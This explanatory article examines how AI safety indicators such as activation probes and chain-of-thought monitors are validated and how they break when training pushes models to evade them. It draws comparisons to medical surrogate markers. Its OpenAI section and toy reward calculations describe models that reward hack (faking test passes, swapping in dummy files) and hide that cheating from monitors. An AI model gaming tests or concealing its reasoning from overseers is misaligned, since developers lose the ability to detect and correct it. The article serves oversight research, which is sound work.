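# Testing whether AI safety indicators survive models that learn to evade them

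## What is a safety indicator, and how is one normally validated?

A safety indicator is a measurement of an AI model that serves as evidence of dangerous behavior or of its absence. The models here are large language models, neural networks that take in text and continue it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies now run many of them as agents, which write code and operate other software for long stretches with nobody watching. An agent may lie to its user, cheat on a test or tamper with the work. The developer often can't observe this directly, because no one can read every transcript and a good lie looks like an honest answer. So developers measure something easier to measure that tends to accompany the behavior, and they act on the result. Ordinary validation shows whether the measurement works on the data at hand. Finding out whether it still works once a model has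 learned to lower it is harder and requires a different test.

An indicator becomes a monitor when someone uses it to flag some of a model's runs. AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use AI models as monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation group METR. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists the agent's actions, outputs, internal activations and written reasoning as inputs a monitor can use. Most of the evidence on evasion concerns two indicators: the linear probe, which uses activations, and the chain-of-thought monitor, which uses the written reasoning.

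### Linear probes

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns such a list into a score. Call the list at one layer **x**. The probe has one weight for every number in it, together written **w**, and a constant b, and it computes

p = σ(**w** · **x** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

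The weighted sum can take any value, and the logistic function σ maps it to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. A response has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is to average the weighted sums over all tokens and then apply σ. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as a baseline for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

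To learn the weights, researchers collect texts, label each one 1 if it has the property they want to detect and 0 if it does not, run them through the language model and record the activations. Training then adjusts **w** and b to reduce a penalty of −log p for each example labeled 1 and −log(1 − p) for each example labeled 0, so confident wrong scores get the largest penalties. The language model itself does not change. For deception, the labels usually come from the instructions given to the model. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), half of the training examples ask the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements, and the other half ask it to pretend to be an honest one. The trained probe scores every token of a response, and the average is the response's deception score.

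Probes are attractive largely because they need almost no extra compute, since the model already computes the activations they use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

Turning a score into a decision requires someone to choose a threshold. One common method runs the probe on harmless text and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of that text exceeds. Another weights each kind of error by how bad it is. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on innocent questions that resemble attacks, then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a validation set. Those weights reflect a judgment about how bad false alarms are in a consumer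 product, and a laboratory monitoring its own agents for sabotage might well choose different ones.

### Chain-of-thought monitors

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. A CoT monitor is a second language model that reads and judges this reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) gives an example. The researchers put a hint toward one answer in the prompt and wanted to detect when a model had chosen its answer because of the hint and then written reasoning to justify it. Their monitor, a small OpenAI model, received the prompt with the hint, the model's reasoning, its final answer and a short description of how the hint had been inserted. The monitor returned a yes or no on whether the model would probably have answered differently without the hint, and a score between 0 and 1.

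In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute set up the same kind of judge to detect lies. It read the whole transcript except the operator's opening instructions, which might have contained an order to lie, and rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counted as a lie. The researchers chose this threshold by rule of thumb and did not tune it on data. This approach doesn't require training a classifier, but the result depends on how capable the judge is and, above all, on how much of its relevant reasoning the watched model writes out.

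Developers combine the two indicators. OpenAI described how it does this in a post of October 29, 2026, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* summarizes. Activation probes screen the traffic first and are set to miss little, even if that means more false alarms. A model-based reviewer then checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. For its frontier training runs, OpenAI skips the probes and sends activity straight to the reviewer.

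### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

To validate an indicator, researchers compare its flags with the ground truth, a record of whether the behavior occurred that does not depend on the indicator. Recall is the share of true cases that the indicator flags, and the miss rate is the rest. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful, and that an indicator has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

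| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

Harmless runs are so much more common than harmful ones that more than half of the alarms are false, even though the indicator is wrong about only 1% of harmless runs. If only 10 of the 10,000 runs were harmful, fewer than one alarm in eleven would be real.

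The number of alarms alone is a poor guide to safety. If it drops from 194 to 119 after a model update, harmful runs may have fallen from 100 to 20 while the indicator worked as before, or there may still be 100 harmful runs and recall may have fallen to 20%. Finding out which happened requires ground truth, which is hard to get in live traffic. A random 5% sample of the 9,806 unflagged runs would contain about 490 transcripts and would have a more than 75% chance of including none of the five missed cases. Validation therefore relies on test sets in which researchers know, or believe they know, which cases are bad.

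Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. To compare indicators without fixing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. They then measure the area under this curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect indicator has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

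A high AUROC can hide weak performance at the thresholds people would use in practice. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a bad answer could do harm. The probes therefore target a property of the conversation rather than misconduct by the model. They were trained on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on six datasets from other sources, a broader test than many validations include, and their mean AUROC was above 0.91. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. In the 10,000-run example, that would mean 57 misses and 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that such a probe could not be used alone where false alarms would affect users, but could serve as a first filter. They also noted that GPT-4o had labeled both the training and the test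 data, so the probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, although checks by human annotators showed substantial agreement with its labels.

### A deception probe on trial

The best-known validation of a deception probe is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt the probe, describe the method. Each training example pairs an instruction to be honest or deceptive with a short factual statement that has its last five words removed. The probe is trained on the model's activations at the last five remaining tokens. An answer's score is the probe's average output over the answer's tokens. The threshold is set on harmless everyday completions, at a nominal 1% false positive rate. The test cases look quite different from the training data. In one, the model role-plays a trading bot that receives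 an inside tip, may trade on it, and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information.

The reported recall was at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method as described averages the scores within each harmless response and sets the threshold so that 1% of responses exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all responses and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, so the 1% referred to tokens. With the threshold set as described, recall fell to 73.2%. In the 10,000-run example, misses would rise from 4 to about 27. A probe with 73% recall is still useful, but a safety argument that relied on 96% would be badly wrong because of a few lines of calibration code unrelated to deception.

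A deeper worry is that the labels may be wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether the model in the trading scenario is deceiving anyone. It is told to play a bot called Alpha with an elaborate persona, so it may treat the exchange as fiction and not be lying to the real user. Chughtai is an author of both papers, so this is partly self-criticism. Other test cases are ambiguous too. A model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may be acting on reflex, and a prompt meant to induce a lie may instead change what the model believes. For example, a Gemini model that had been told it was Qwen, a rival model, was very hard to convince otherwise. High recall on role-played lies shows that a detector can catch that kind of lie. Checking whether this carries over to a model that deceives its developers for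 its own purposes would require confirmed examples, which Smith and colleagues argue the field lacks.

Cooney and colleagues built somewhat better examples. They trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief or habit, such as a conviction that the user is female, and to deny it when asked, and they kept only the runs in which the written reasoning showed the belief. The deception probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest answers it correctly passes) was 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies but 0.52 on the trained models, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's scores still carried some signal, but little of it was usable at the threshold set on everyday text. The probe also did poorly when the researchers merely prompted a model into the hidden-gender behavior, which suggests that the kind of lie was at least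 part of the problem. The CoT judge performed best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected runs with readable reasoning.

### The assumption behind the figures

Applying a recall figure from a validation to next month's model assumes that the later model, and the work it does, resemble what the researchers tested. This assumption sometimes holds. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. On one set of safe and unsafe prompts, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This suggests that the probes still ranked cases about as well, though the old threshold may not give the old false positive rate. The assumption can also fail when the model stays the same and nobody is trying to evade the probe.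 In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, the simple averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attack prompts and 99.13% of attacks placed in long stretches of code, where a brief request hardly changes an average over so many tokens.

The figure also assumes that nothing has pushed the model to change its signal, which depends partly on how developers train it. A language model first learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt with a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of output that earned high rewards more likely. The behavior that earns high rewards may not be what the designers wanted. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to rig the tests instead of fixing the program, which is known as reward hacking.

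An indicator can become part of what training rewards, for instance when developers subtract its score from the reward. Training then favors lower scores even if only the signal changes and the behavior does not improve. None of the training in the studies above rewarded a model for a lower score, and Cooney and colleagues list this among the limitations of their tests.

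## Why can AI indicators be optimized against when most medical biomarkers cannot?

Doctors and drug regulators also act on measurements that stand in for something harder to observe. A biomarker is a measured characteristic of the body, such as blood pressure or the amount of HIV in the blood, that indicates how a healthy process, a disease or a treatment is going. When a clinical trial uses a biomarker in place of the outcome that matters to patients, the biomarker is called a surrogate endpoint. A trial of a blood-pressure drug can finish in months if it measures blood pressure, but may need years if it counts strokes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of trials that use a surrogate as their main outcome at between 17% and 78%, depending on the disease and the definition.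 Medicine therefore has long experience with the problem AI developers now face, but unlike an AI model, a patient's body is not retrained on its test results.

### How medicine validates a marker

The standard American terms for validating biomarkers come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). Analytical validation shows that a test measures the biomarker accurately and repeatably, and clinical validation shows that the biomarker predicts or measures the condition of interest. The deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raised both kinds of problem. The calibration error in its code was an analytical failure, while the doubt about whether a role-playing trading bot is lying to anyone concerns clinical validity.

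A biomarker also needs a stated context of use. A blood-pressure reading depends on whether the patient is lying down or standing, at home or in a clinic. How much evidence is enough depends on the biomarker's purpose. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group points out that approving a drug based on a biomarker has different implications from using the same biomarker to choose trial participants.

Surrogate endpoints face the hardest requirement. It is not enough that patients with a worse marker tend to have worse outcomes. There must be evidence that when a treatment changes the marker, the outcome changes too, and this generally means data from several randomized trials. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, gave the requirement an exact form. Let x be the treatment a patient receives, S the history of the marker up to time t, and h the rate at which surviving patients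 die at time t. Prentice's two main conditions are

h(t | S, x) = h(t | S) and h(t | S) ≠ h(t).

The first condition is that the marker captures the treatment's whole effect on survival, so once we know the marker's history, knowing which treatment the patient received does not help us predict the risk of death any better. The second is that the marker provides some information about the risk of death. Prentice also excludes cases in which a treatment changes the marker in ways that cancel out and leave the average risk the same.

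A marker is therefore a valid surrogate only for a particular set of treatments. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably wouldn't in a trial of cholesterol drugs. The condition fails whenever a treatment affects survival by a route that bypasses the marker. For instance, a cancer drug may shrink tumors but also poison the patient.

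The same condition can be applied to AI if a training method replaces the drug and an indicator replaces the marker. Among models with the same indicator score, those trained with the method should misbehave no more often than those trained without it. An indicator could easily meet this condition for ordinary training but fail it for training that penalizes the score.

Medicine has not solved the problem of validating indicators either, and it does not meet its own standard. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an overview from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes Prentice's criteria as too strict for practice, since a marker rarely captures the whole effect of a treatment. Statisticians now mostly ask whether, across many randomized trials, the treatments that improved the marker more also improved the outcome more. The answer can differ even between closely related diseases.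 For example, the time patients live without their cancer getting worse predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The overview also cites a review of 37 surrogate markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published an analysis pooling trials to check the link to patient outcomes, and only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations.

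### The arrhythmia trial

The best-known failure of a plausible marker came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Many survivors of a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Having more than ten of these an hour strongly predicts sudden death. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would save lives.

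CAST tested this with three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and used portable heart recordings to confirm that a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). They then randomly assigned only those 1,727 to stay on an active drug or take a placebo. This was a very favorable test of the marker, because everyone who stayed on a drug had already shown the improvement doctors hoped for.

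Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, against 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The relative difference was larger for arrhythmia deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests combined, at 33 against 9. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. The medical digest Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on either drug and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated.

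The drugs would have looked successful from the heart recordings alone. The extra beats did predict death among untreated patients, but that correlation was not enough to predict what would happen when a drug removed the beats. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group suggests that such failures may occur because a treatment has several effects, some unexpected, that influence the marker and the outcome differently.

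The marker in CAST failed simply because someone intervened, since the heart had no way to respond to the reading. A change in training could break an AI indicator in the same way. Suppose that fine-tuning a model to be more polite happens to weaken the activations that a deception probe relies on. The probe's score would drop and the model would lie as often as before, even if neither the model nor its developers tried to conceal anything.

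Many medical markers remain useful when treatments target them. Regulators approve drugs because they lower blood pressure, LDL cholesterol or the amount of HIV in the blood. A marker is more reliable when it lies directly on the path from cause to disease, or is the disease itself. In hepatitis C, for example, doctors consider a patient cured if the virus is absent twelve weeks after treatment. Similarly, an AI indicator should be more reliable if the model needs the measured thing to misbehave. If a model can't carry out a complicated sabotage without writing out a plan, a monitor that reads the plan is more likely to keep working under optimization pressure than one that reacts to guilty-sounding phrases.

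### When the thing being tested can respond

In CAST, the recording went only to a doctor, and the heart's cells did not change in response to it. After every attempt at every task, a language model's developer can feed the indicator's output to the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. This is the main reason people can optimize an AI model against an indicator in a way they can't optimize a patient's body against a blood test.

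Medicine involves optimization too, but mostly of the drugs. A company may test many compounds until it finds one that changes the marker. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. The Institute for Progress recounts that several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow cognitive decline. The drug later left the market. Each round of this search takes years, and patients' brains do not adapt in response to it.

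Malaria comes closer to the AI case. The most common rapid tests for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, detect a protein called HRP2 that the parasite releases into the blood. Some parasites lack the gene for HRP2 but still cause malaria. Tests that rely on the protein can miss them, especially if they also lack a closely related protein that some of these tests detect. Where health workers treat only people who test positive, testing selects for these parasites, because they escape treatment and have more time to spread. This doesn't explain every case, since such parasites also occur where clinics mainly diagnose malaria under a microscope.

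Selection can favor parasites that a test misses, even though no parasite knows about the test or tries to fool it. The same can happen with a model in training. The obvious remedy is to test for something the parasite needs, which also fits what hepatitis C suggests about robust markers. Some rapid tests detect an enzyme that the parasite needs to produce energy, which it can't discard as easily as a protein it can live without.

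Athletes who dope can deliberately plan how to pass a test. The hormone EPO improves endurance by raising the number of red blood cells. In 1997, when there was no accepted test for EPO, professional cycling began to bar male riders whose red cells made up more than 50% of their blood volume. A rider who doped could have his blood measured and stay just below the limit. The rule probably restrained the most dangerous doses, but a reading of 49% did little to show whether a rider was clean. Riders knew the threshold, understood what the measurement was for and had a strong reason to pass.

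Medicine and sport also have indicators that their subjects can adapt to, so the difference from AI is one of degree and speed. A parasite lineage gets feedback only through infections, missed diagnoses and mosquito bites, and a cyclist gets it over a season, while a model in training can get it thousands of times in a single run. Training also uses each result more efficiently than natural selection does. If the indicator is a simple formula, like a linear probe, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the score, whereas a parasite population has to wait for a useful mutation.

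### A reward that includes the indicator

The most direct way to put an indicator into training is a penalized reward:

R = R_task − λ · I

R_task is the reward for completing the task, I is the indicator's score, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the score matters. The formula has terms only for task success and the score, not for behavior.

Imagine a programming task with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. Honest work passes 30% of the time. Cheating always passes. The indicator gives honest attempts a score of 0.05 on average and cheating a score of 0.9, except for some unusual instances of cheating that score only 0.1. The average rewards are as follows:

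| Kind of attempt | Task reward | Indicator score | R when λ = 0.5 | R when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Cheating with a high score | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Cheating with a low score | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With λ at 0.5, even obvious cheating earns at least as much reward as honest work. With λ at 1, obvious cheating earns less than honest work, but cheating with a low score still earns more than three times as much. The developer would have to raise λ above 14 to make low-scoring cheating earn less than honest work. At that point, an increase of 0.07 in an honest attempt's score would cancel out roughly the whole reward for solving the task, and the model would learn mainly to avoid anything that looks even slightly suspicious.

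A penalty doesn't always backfire, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model produces. If the model never cheats while scoring low on the indicator, a penalty with λ at 1 will push it toward honest work, as the developer intended. If it occasionally does, training will make those attempts more common. The outcome depends on the model, the task and the indicator, and researchers have tested it with both monitors of written reasoning and activation probes.

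As in the earlier example of a model update, a drop in flags won't tell the developer which outcome occurred. The number of flags is

flags = (true cases × recall) + (harmless cases × false positive rate).

Suppose that a model cheats in 200 of 1,000 runs, and that a monitor has 90% recall and raises no false alarms. It flags 180 runs. After training with a penalty, it flags 18. Several explanations fit equally well:

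| | Runs with cheating | Recall | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| After: the model cheats less | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| After: some of each | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| After: the monitor catches less | 200 | 9% | 18 |

Training could also reduce the number of flags by removing false alarms. If the monitor flags 5% of the 800 harmless runs as well, it starts with 220 flags, and training could remove the 40 false alarms without affecting any case of cheating.

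Here a small amount of ground truth would separate these explanations. Of the 982 runs the monitor leaves unflagged after training, 2 involve cheating if the model has improved and 182 do if it hasn't. Checking 30 of these runs at random has about a 6% chance of finding any cheating in the first case and a more than 99% chance in the second. This works only because cheating was so common to begin with and the person checking can recognize it without the monitor. A programmer can run further tests on the code, but there may be no comparable test for a lie about what a model believes or intends.

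### Four ways a measure can come apart from its goal

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The paper is about metrics in general, but all four can affect a safety indicator.

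In the regressional variant, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise. Picking the cases with the highest M also favors cases where the noise happens to be high, so their G is lower than their M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest players are probably better than average, but they are unlikely to be the best. An indicator under this kind of pressure is still useful, but it overestimates the goal.

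The extremal variant is more serious. Optimization moves the system into a region where the old relationship between the indicator and its target no longer holds. For example, researchers train a probe on activations a model produced at one time, and further training may lead to activations unlike any in that data. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behavior can change sharply and with little warning.

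El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when further optimization stops helping the goal and a strong one when it does harm. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. Ordinary validation provides little information about the tail. If an indicator makes no large errors on 3,000 test cases, its rate of large errors could still be about 0.1%. A training run with a million similar attempts could then contain around a thousand large errors, each of which would earn an undeserved reward.

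The causal variant arises when an intervention changes the connection between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' grades, which raises the measure without helping the students learn. CAST is another example, since the drugs reduced the extra heartbeats without reducing the risk associated with those beats. Training that changes how a model words its reasoning but not its decisions would also fit.

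The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric, and the agent then changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked. A penalized reward has the same form as this new goal, with R_task as the old goal and −λ · I as the metric.

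A penalized reward can train a model to evade an indicator even if the model is not scheming. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection, in which each generation starts from the cases that survived the last. Reinforcement learning works similarly, because the training algorithm favors whatever scored well, whether or not the model represents the indicator at all. Evidence that a model has no wish to deceive its developers therefore would not rule out obfuscation.

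### Where the pressure comes from

A penalty in the reward is the clearest source of optimization pressure, and a developer can avoid it by leaving the indicator out of the reward. Filtering the training data has a similar effect, though it may be less obvious. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs contain cheating, and a monitor with 90% recall flags 180 of them. If the developer deletes those 180 runs and trains on the other 820, cheating falls from 20% of the data to about 2.4%. But the 20 remaining cases are all ones the monitor missed, so any cheating the model still learns from them will tend to be of a kind the monitor doesn't detect.

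Choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, also creates pressure toward low indicator scores. Suppose that 20 checkpoints cheat equally often, that the indicator flags 10% of each one's runs on average, and that the developer tests each on 200 runs. By chance alone, the best-looking checkpoint will typically have a flag rate of about 6%. Retesting it on new runs would correct this, but would not help if the checkpoints differ in how visible their cheating is. A checkpoint that cheats in 10% of runs and is caught 90% of the time has a flag rate of 9%. One that cheats in 15% of runs and is caught 40% of the time has a flag rate of 6%, so the comparison would tend to favor it even on new runs. A team that keeps adjusting its training method until the indicator looks good also selects for low scores, even if no model is ever penalized for being flagged.

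Training can also make an indicator less reliable through rewards that have nothing to do with it. The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its final answer, so rewarding harmless-looking answers may make the reasoning look more harmless too. Training for brevity may remove the passages that a monitor relied on. Developers therefore can't rule out this problem by checking that the indicator is absent from the reward.

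The last source is the model's own reasoning about being watched. A model may learn from its instructions or its training text that someone monitors what it writes, and it may then write differently. This resembles the cyclist more than the parasite, because the model has to understand something about the test. Since this needs no change in the weights, a model could do it for the first time after release, when the developer has finished validating the indicator. Whether it does will depend partly on how much it can control its own reasoning and activations.

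## What happens when reinforcement learning penalizes flagged reasoning?

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, the starting point for most later work on this question. They trained a model to program using reinforcement learning and included a CoT monitor's verdict in its reward. The penalty reduced cheating at first. With more training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed it, so the monitor stopped flagging it. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking.

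### The OpenAI experiment

A frontier reasoning model worked on realistic software tasks and earned reward when its code passed the tests. It often found easier ways to pass them. *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, from The Decoder, describes a task that called for a complex function. The model worked out that the tests only checked whether the function returned "true", so it wrote a line that did that. In another case, the model had to work around a data-analysis library. It made an empty imitation of the library and replaced 19 project files with dummies until the tests passed. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds a case in which the model decompiled leftover files that contained the solution. Two cheats spread to nearly all the training environments. One ended the program early while reporting success, and the other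 skipped the tests. The researchers had to block both by hand.

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, served as the monitor. The watched model often wrote out its plan to cheat, sometimes with the words "Let's hack", and a monitor that read this reasoning was far more accurate than one that saw only the model's actions. This is plausibly because the same code can be a cheat or an honest shortcut depending on why the model wrote it, and the reasoning usually showed why. Mowshowitz wonders why the action monitor didn't do better on the two widespread cheats. The question is fair, since both leave an obvious trace in the code. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers set up the action monitor.

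Baker and colleagues then compared agents trained with and without a penalty from the monitor in their reward. Early on, the penalized agent became more capable than the unpenalized one and cheated no more often. Later, it began to write harmless-looking reasoning and then cheat in ways the reasoning didn't mention.

To get ground truth on cheating, Baker and colleagues built a honeypot, a simple task with a cheat that is easy to detect without the monitor. Without the penalty, the agent cheated increasingly often during training. With the penalty, it cheated less but still at a fairly high rate, and its cheating no longer set off the monitor. The share of honest successes eventually fell in both runs. Baker and colleagues point out that in real work, where it may be impossible to build such a check, there would be no way to tell that this agent was misbehaving.

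They also tried using the monitor only after training, to discard flagged attempts. The results were mixed.

### Why the penalty works at first

If the model doesn't need to write about a cheat to carry it out, it can leave the cheat out of its reasoning with almost no loss of reward, whereas giving up the cheat loses the task reward. The penalty still doesn't fail immediately, because at the start nearly all of the cheating comes with reasoning that shows it, so training has little hidden cheating to reinforce.

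A small calculation makes the sequence clearer. Take the invented rewards from the earlier programming example with λ at 1: 0.25 for honest work, 0.10 for visible cheating and 0.90 for hidden cheating. Suppose 60% of attempts are honest at first, 39.9% are visible cheating and 0.1% are hidden cheating. In a simplified picture of reinforcement learning, a kind of attempt that starts with share p and earns average reward R has, after t rounds, a share proportional to

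p · e^(R · t).

Dividing by the total gives these percentages:

| Round | Honest work | Visible cheating | Hidden cheating | All cheating | All cheating if there were no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 39.9 | 0.1 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 26.3 | 1.6 | 27.9 | 91.6 |
| 8 | 66.6 | 13.3 | 20.1 | 33.4 | 99.4 |
| 12 | 19.3 | 2.1 | 78.6 | 80.7 | nearly 100 |

Up to round 4, the penalty works as the developer intended. Honest work replaces visible cheating, and hidden cheating is too rare to matter. But hidden cheating earns the most reward, so it grows fastest, and by round 12 the model cheats twice as often as it did at the start. Visible cheating falls in every row, so a developer who watches the flags sees steady progress.

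Real training is messier than this calculation, but the pattern resembles what OpenAI saw, including that the penalized agent cheated less than the unpenalized one. The calculation also suggests why a short experiment can mislead. Hidden cheating would eventually take over unless its starting share were zero, but if it started at one attempt in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would take about 11 more rounds to do so.

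Mowshowitz quotes a 2022 warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect. OpenAI later demonstrated this in a real training setup.

How the monitor fails also matters. Baker and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from legibility. Reasoning is faithful with respect to a behavior if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that behavior, which is close to what Prentice asks of a surrogate marker. It is legible if the monitor can work out what that information means. A better monitor can make up for poor legibility, but it can't recover information missing from the reasoning. The late-stage cheating in OpenAI's run looks mostly like a loss of faithfulness, because the agent did things it hadn't explicitly reasoned about. If so,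 replacing GPT-4o with a stronger monitor would have been of limited help.

### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues recommend that developers put no strong optimization pressure directly on the reasoning of frontier models, at least until someone understands the effects better. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, gives similar advice. The recommendation has a price, because the penalty did make the agent more capable. *A False Average* (2026) credits Baker and colleagues with the name for this price, the monitorability tax. A developer pays it by giving up the improvement in order to keep a monitor that works. (OpenAI has since also used the term for the extra computation a developer may spend to get a more monitorable model.)

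The improvement in this experiment was small, but leaving the reasoning alone has other drawbacks. Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers want to use fewer of them. Users like to read the reasoning, but it may contain things a company doesn't want to show them. Mowshowitz suggests showing users a summary whenever the full text is unsafe, which seems workable. He also thinks a self-interested company should often leave the reasoning alone anyway, since a slightly more reliable agent is worth a lot of extra computation on important tasks. That argument is weaker for a company that can't tell how much its agent's unreliability hurts it, and hidden cheating makes that harm hard to see.

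Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic whom Mowshowitz quotes, raises a different objection. He agrees that developers should probably not optimize against reasoning, but worries that people treat avoiding it as a cure-all. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning even if no one had trained it to.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Baker and colleagues tested one developer's models on programming tasks and used one method of turning a fixed monitor's verdict into a penalty. Outsiders could not repeat the work because it ran on OpenAI's private systems. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* later reproduced the effect on open models in two honeypot environments. One uses basic programming problems that also have an honest solution, so cheating was not the model's only option.

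*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind in which each programming problem has three tests. The model sees two of them and earns 1 point if its code passes both. A monitor reads the prompt and the reasoning, then adds a point if it sees no cheating or subtracts one if it does. The third test doesn't affect the reward and provides the ground truth on whether the program works.

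In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers trained a small open model to pass the visible tests while evading a CoT monitor. After this training, the monitor flagged 1.4% of dishonest runs and 2.9% of honest ones, so a flag had become weak evidence of honesty.

In the same work, further training partly reversed the damage, which is the most encouraging result so far. The researchers rewarded reasoning that carries information about the model's output. This raised recall to 54.5%, but the monitor then also flagged 20.1% of the runs without cheating. When they added a term that limits how far the model drifts from a reference copy, recall rose only to 37.4%, but the monitor flagged just 3.9% of the runs without cheating. The second version also raised the share of genuinely correct solutions from 11.2% to 48.6%, so much of the benefit came from the model cheating less. The monitor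 was still poor, since it missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. A developer without something like the held-out tests might not know that the model needed repair.

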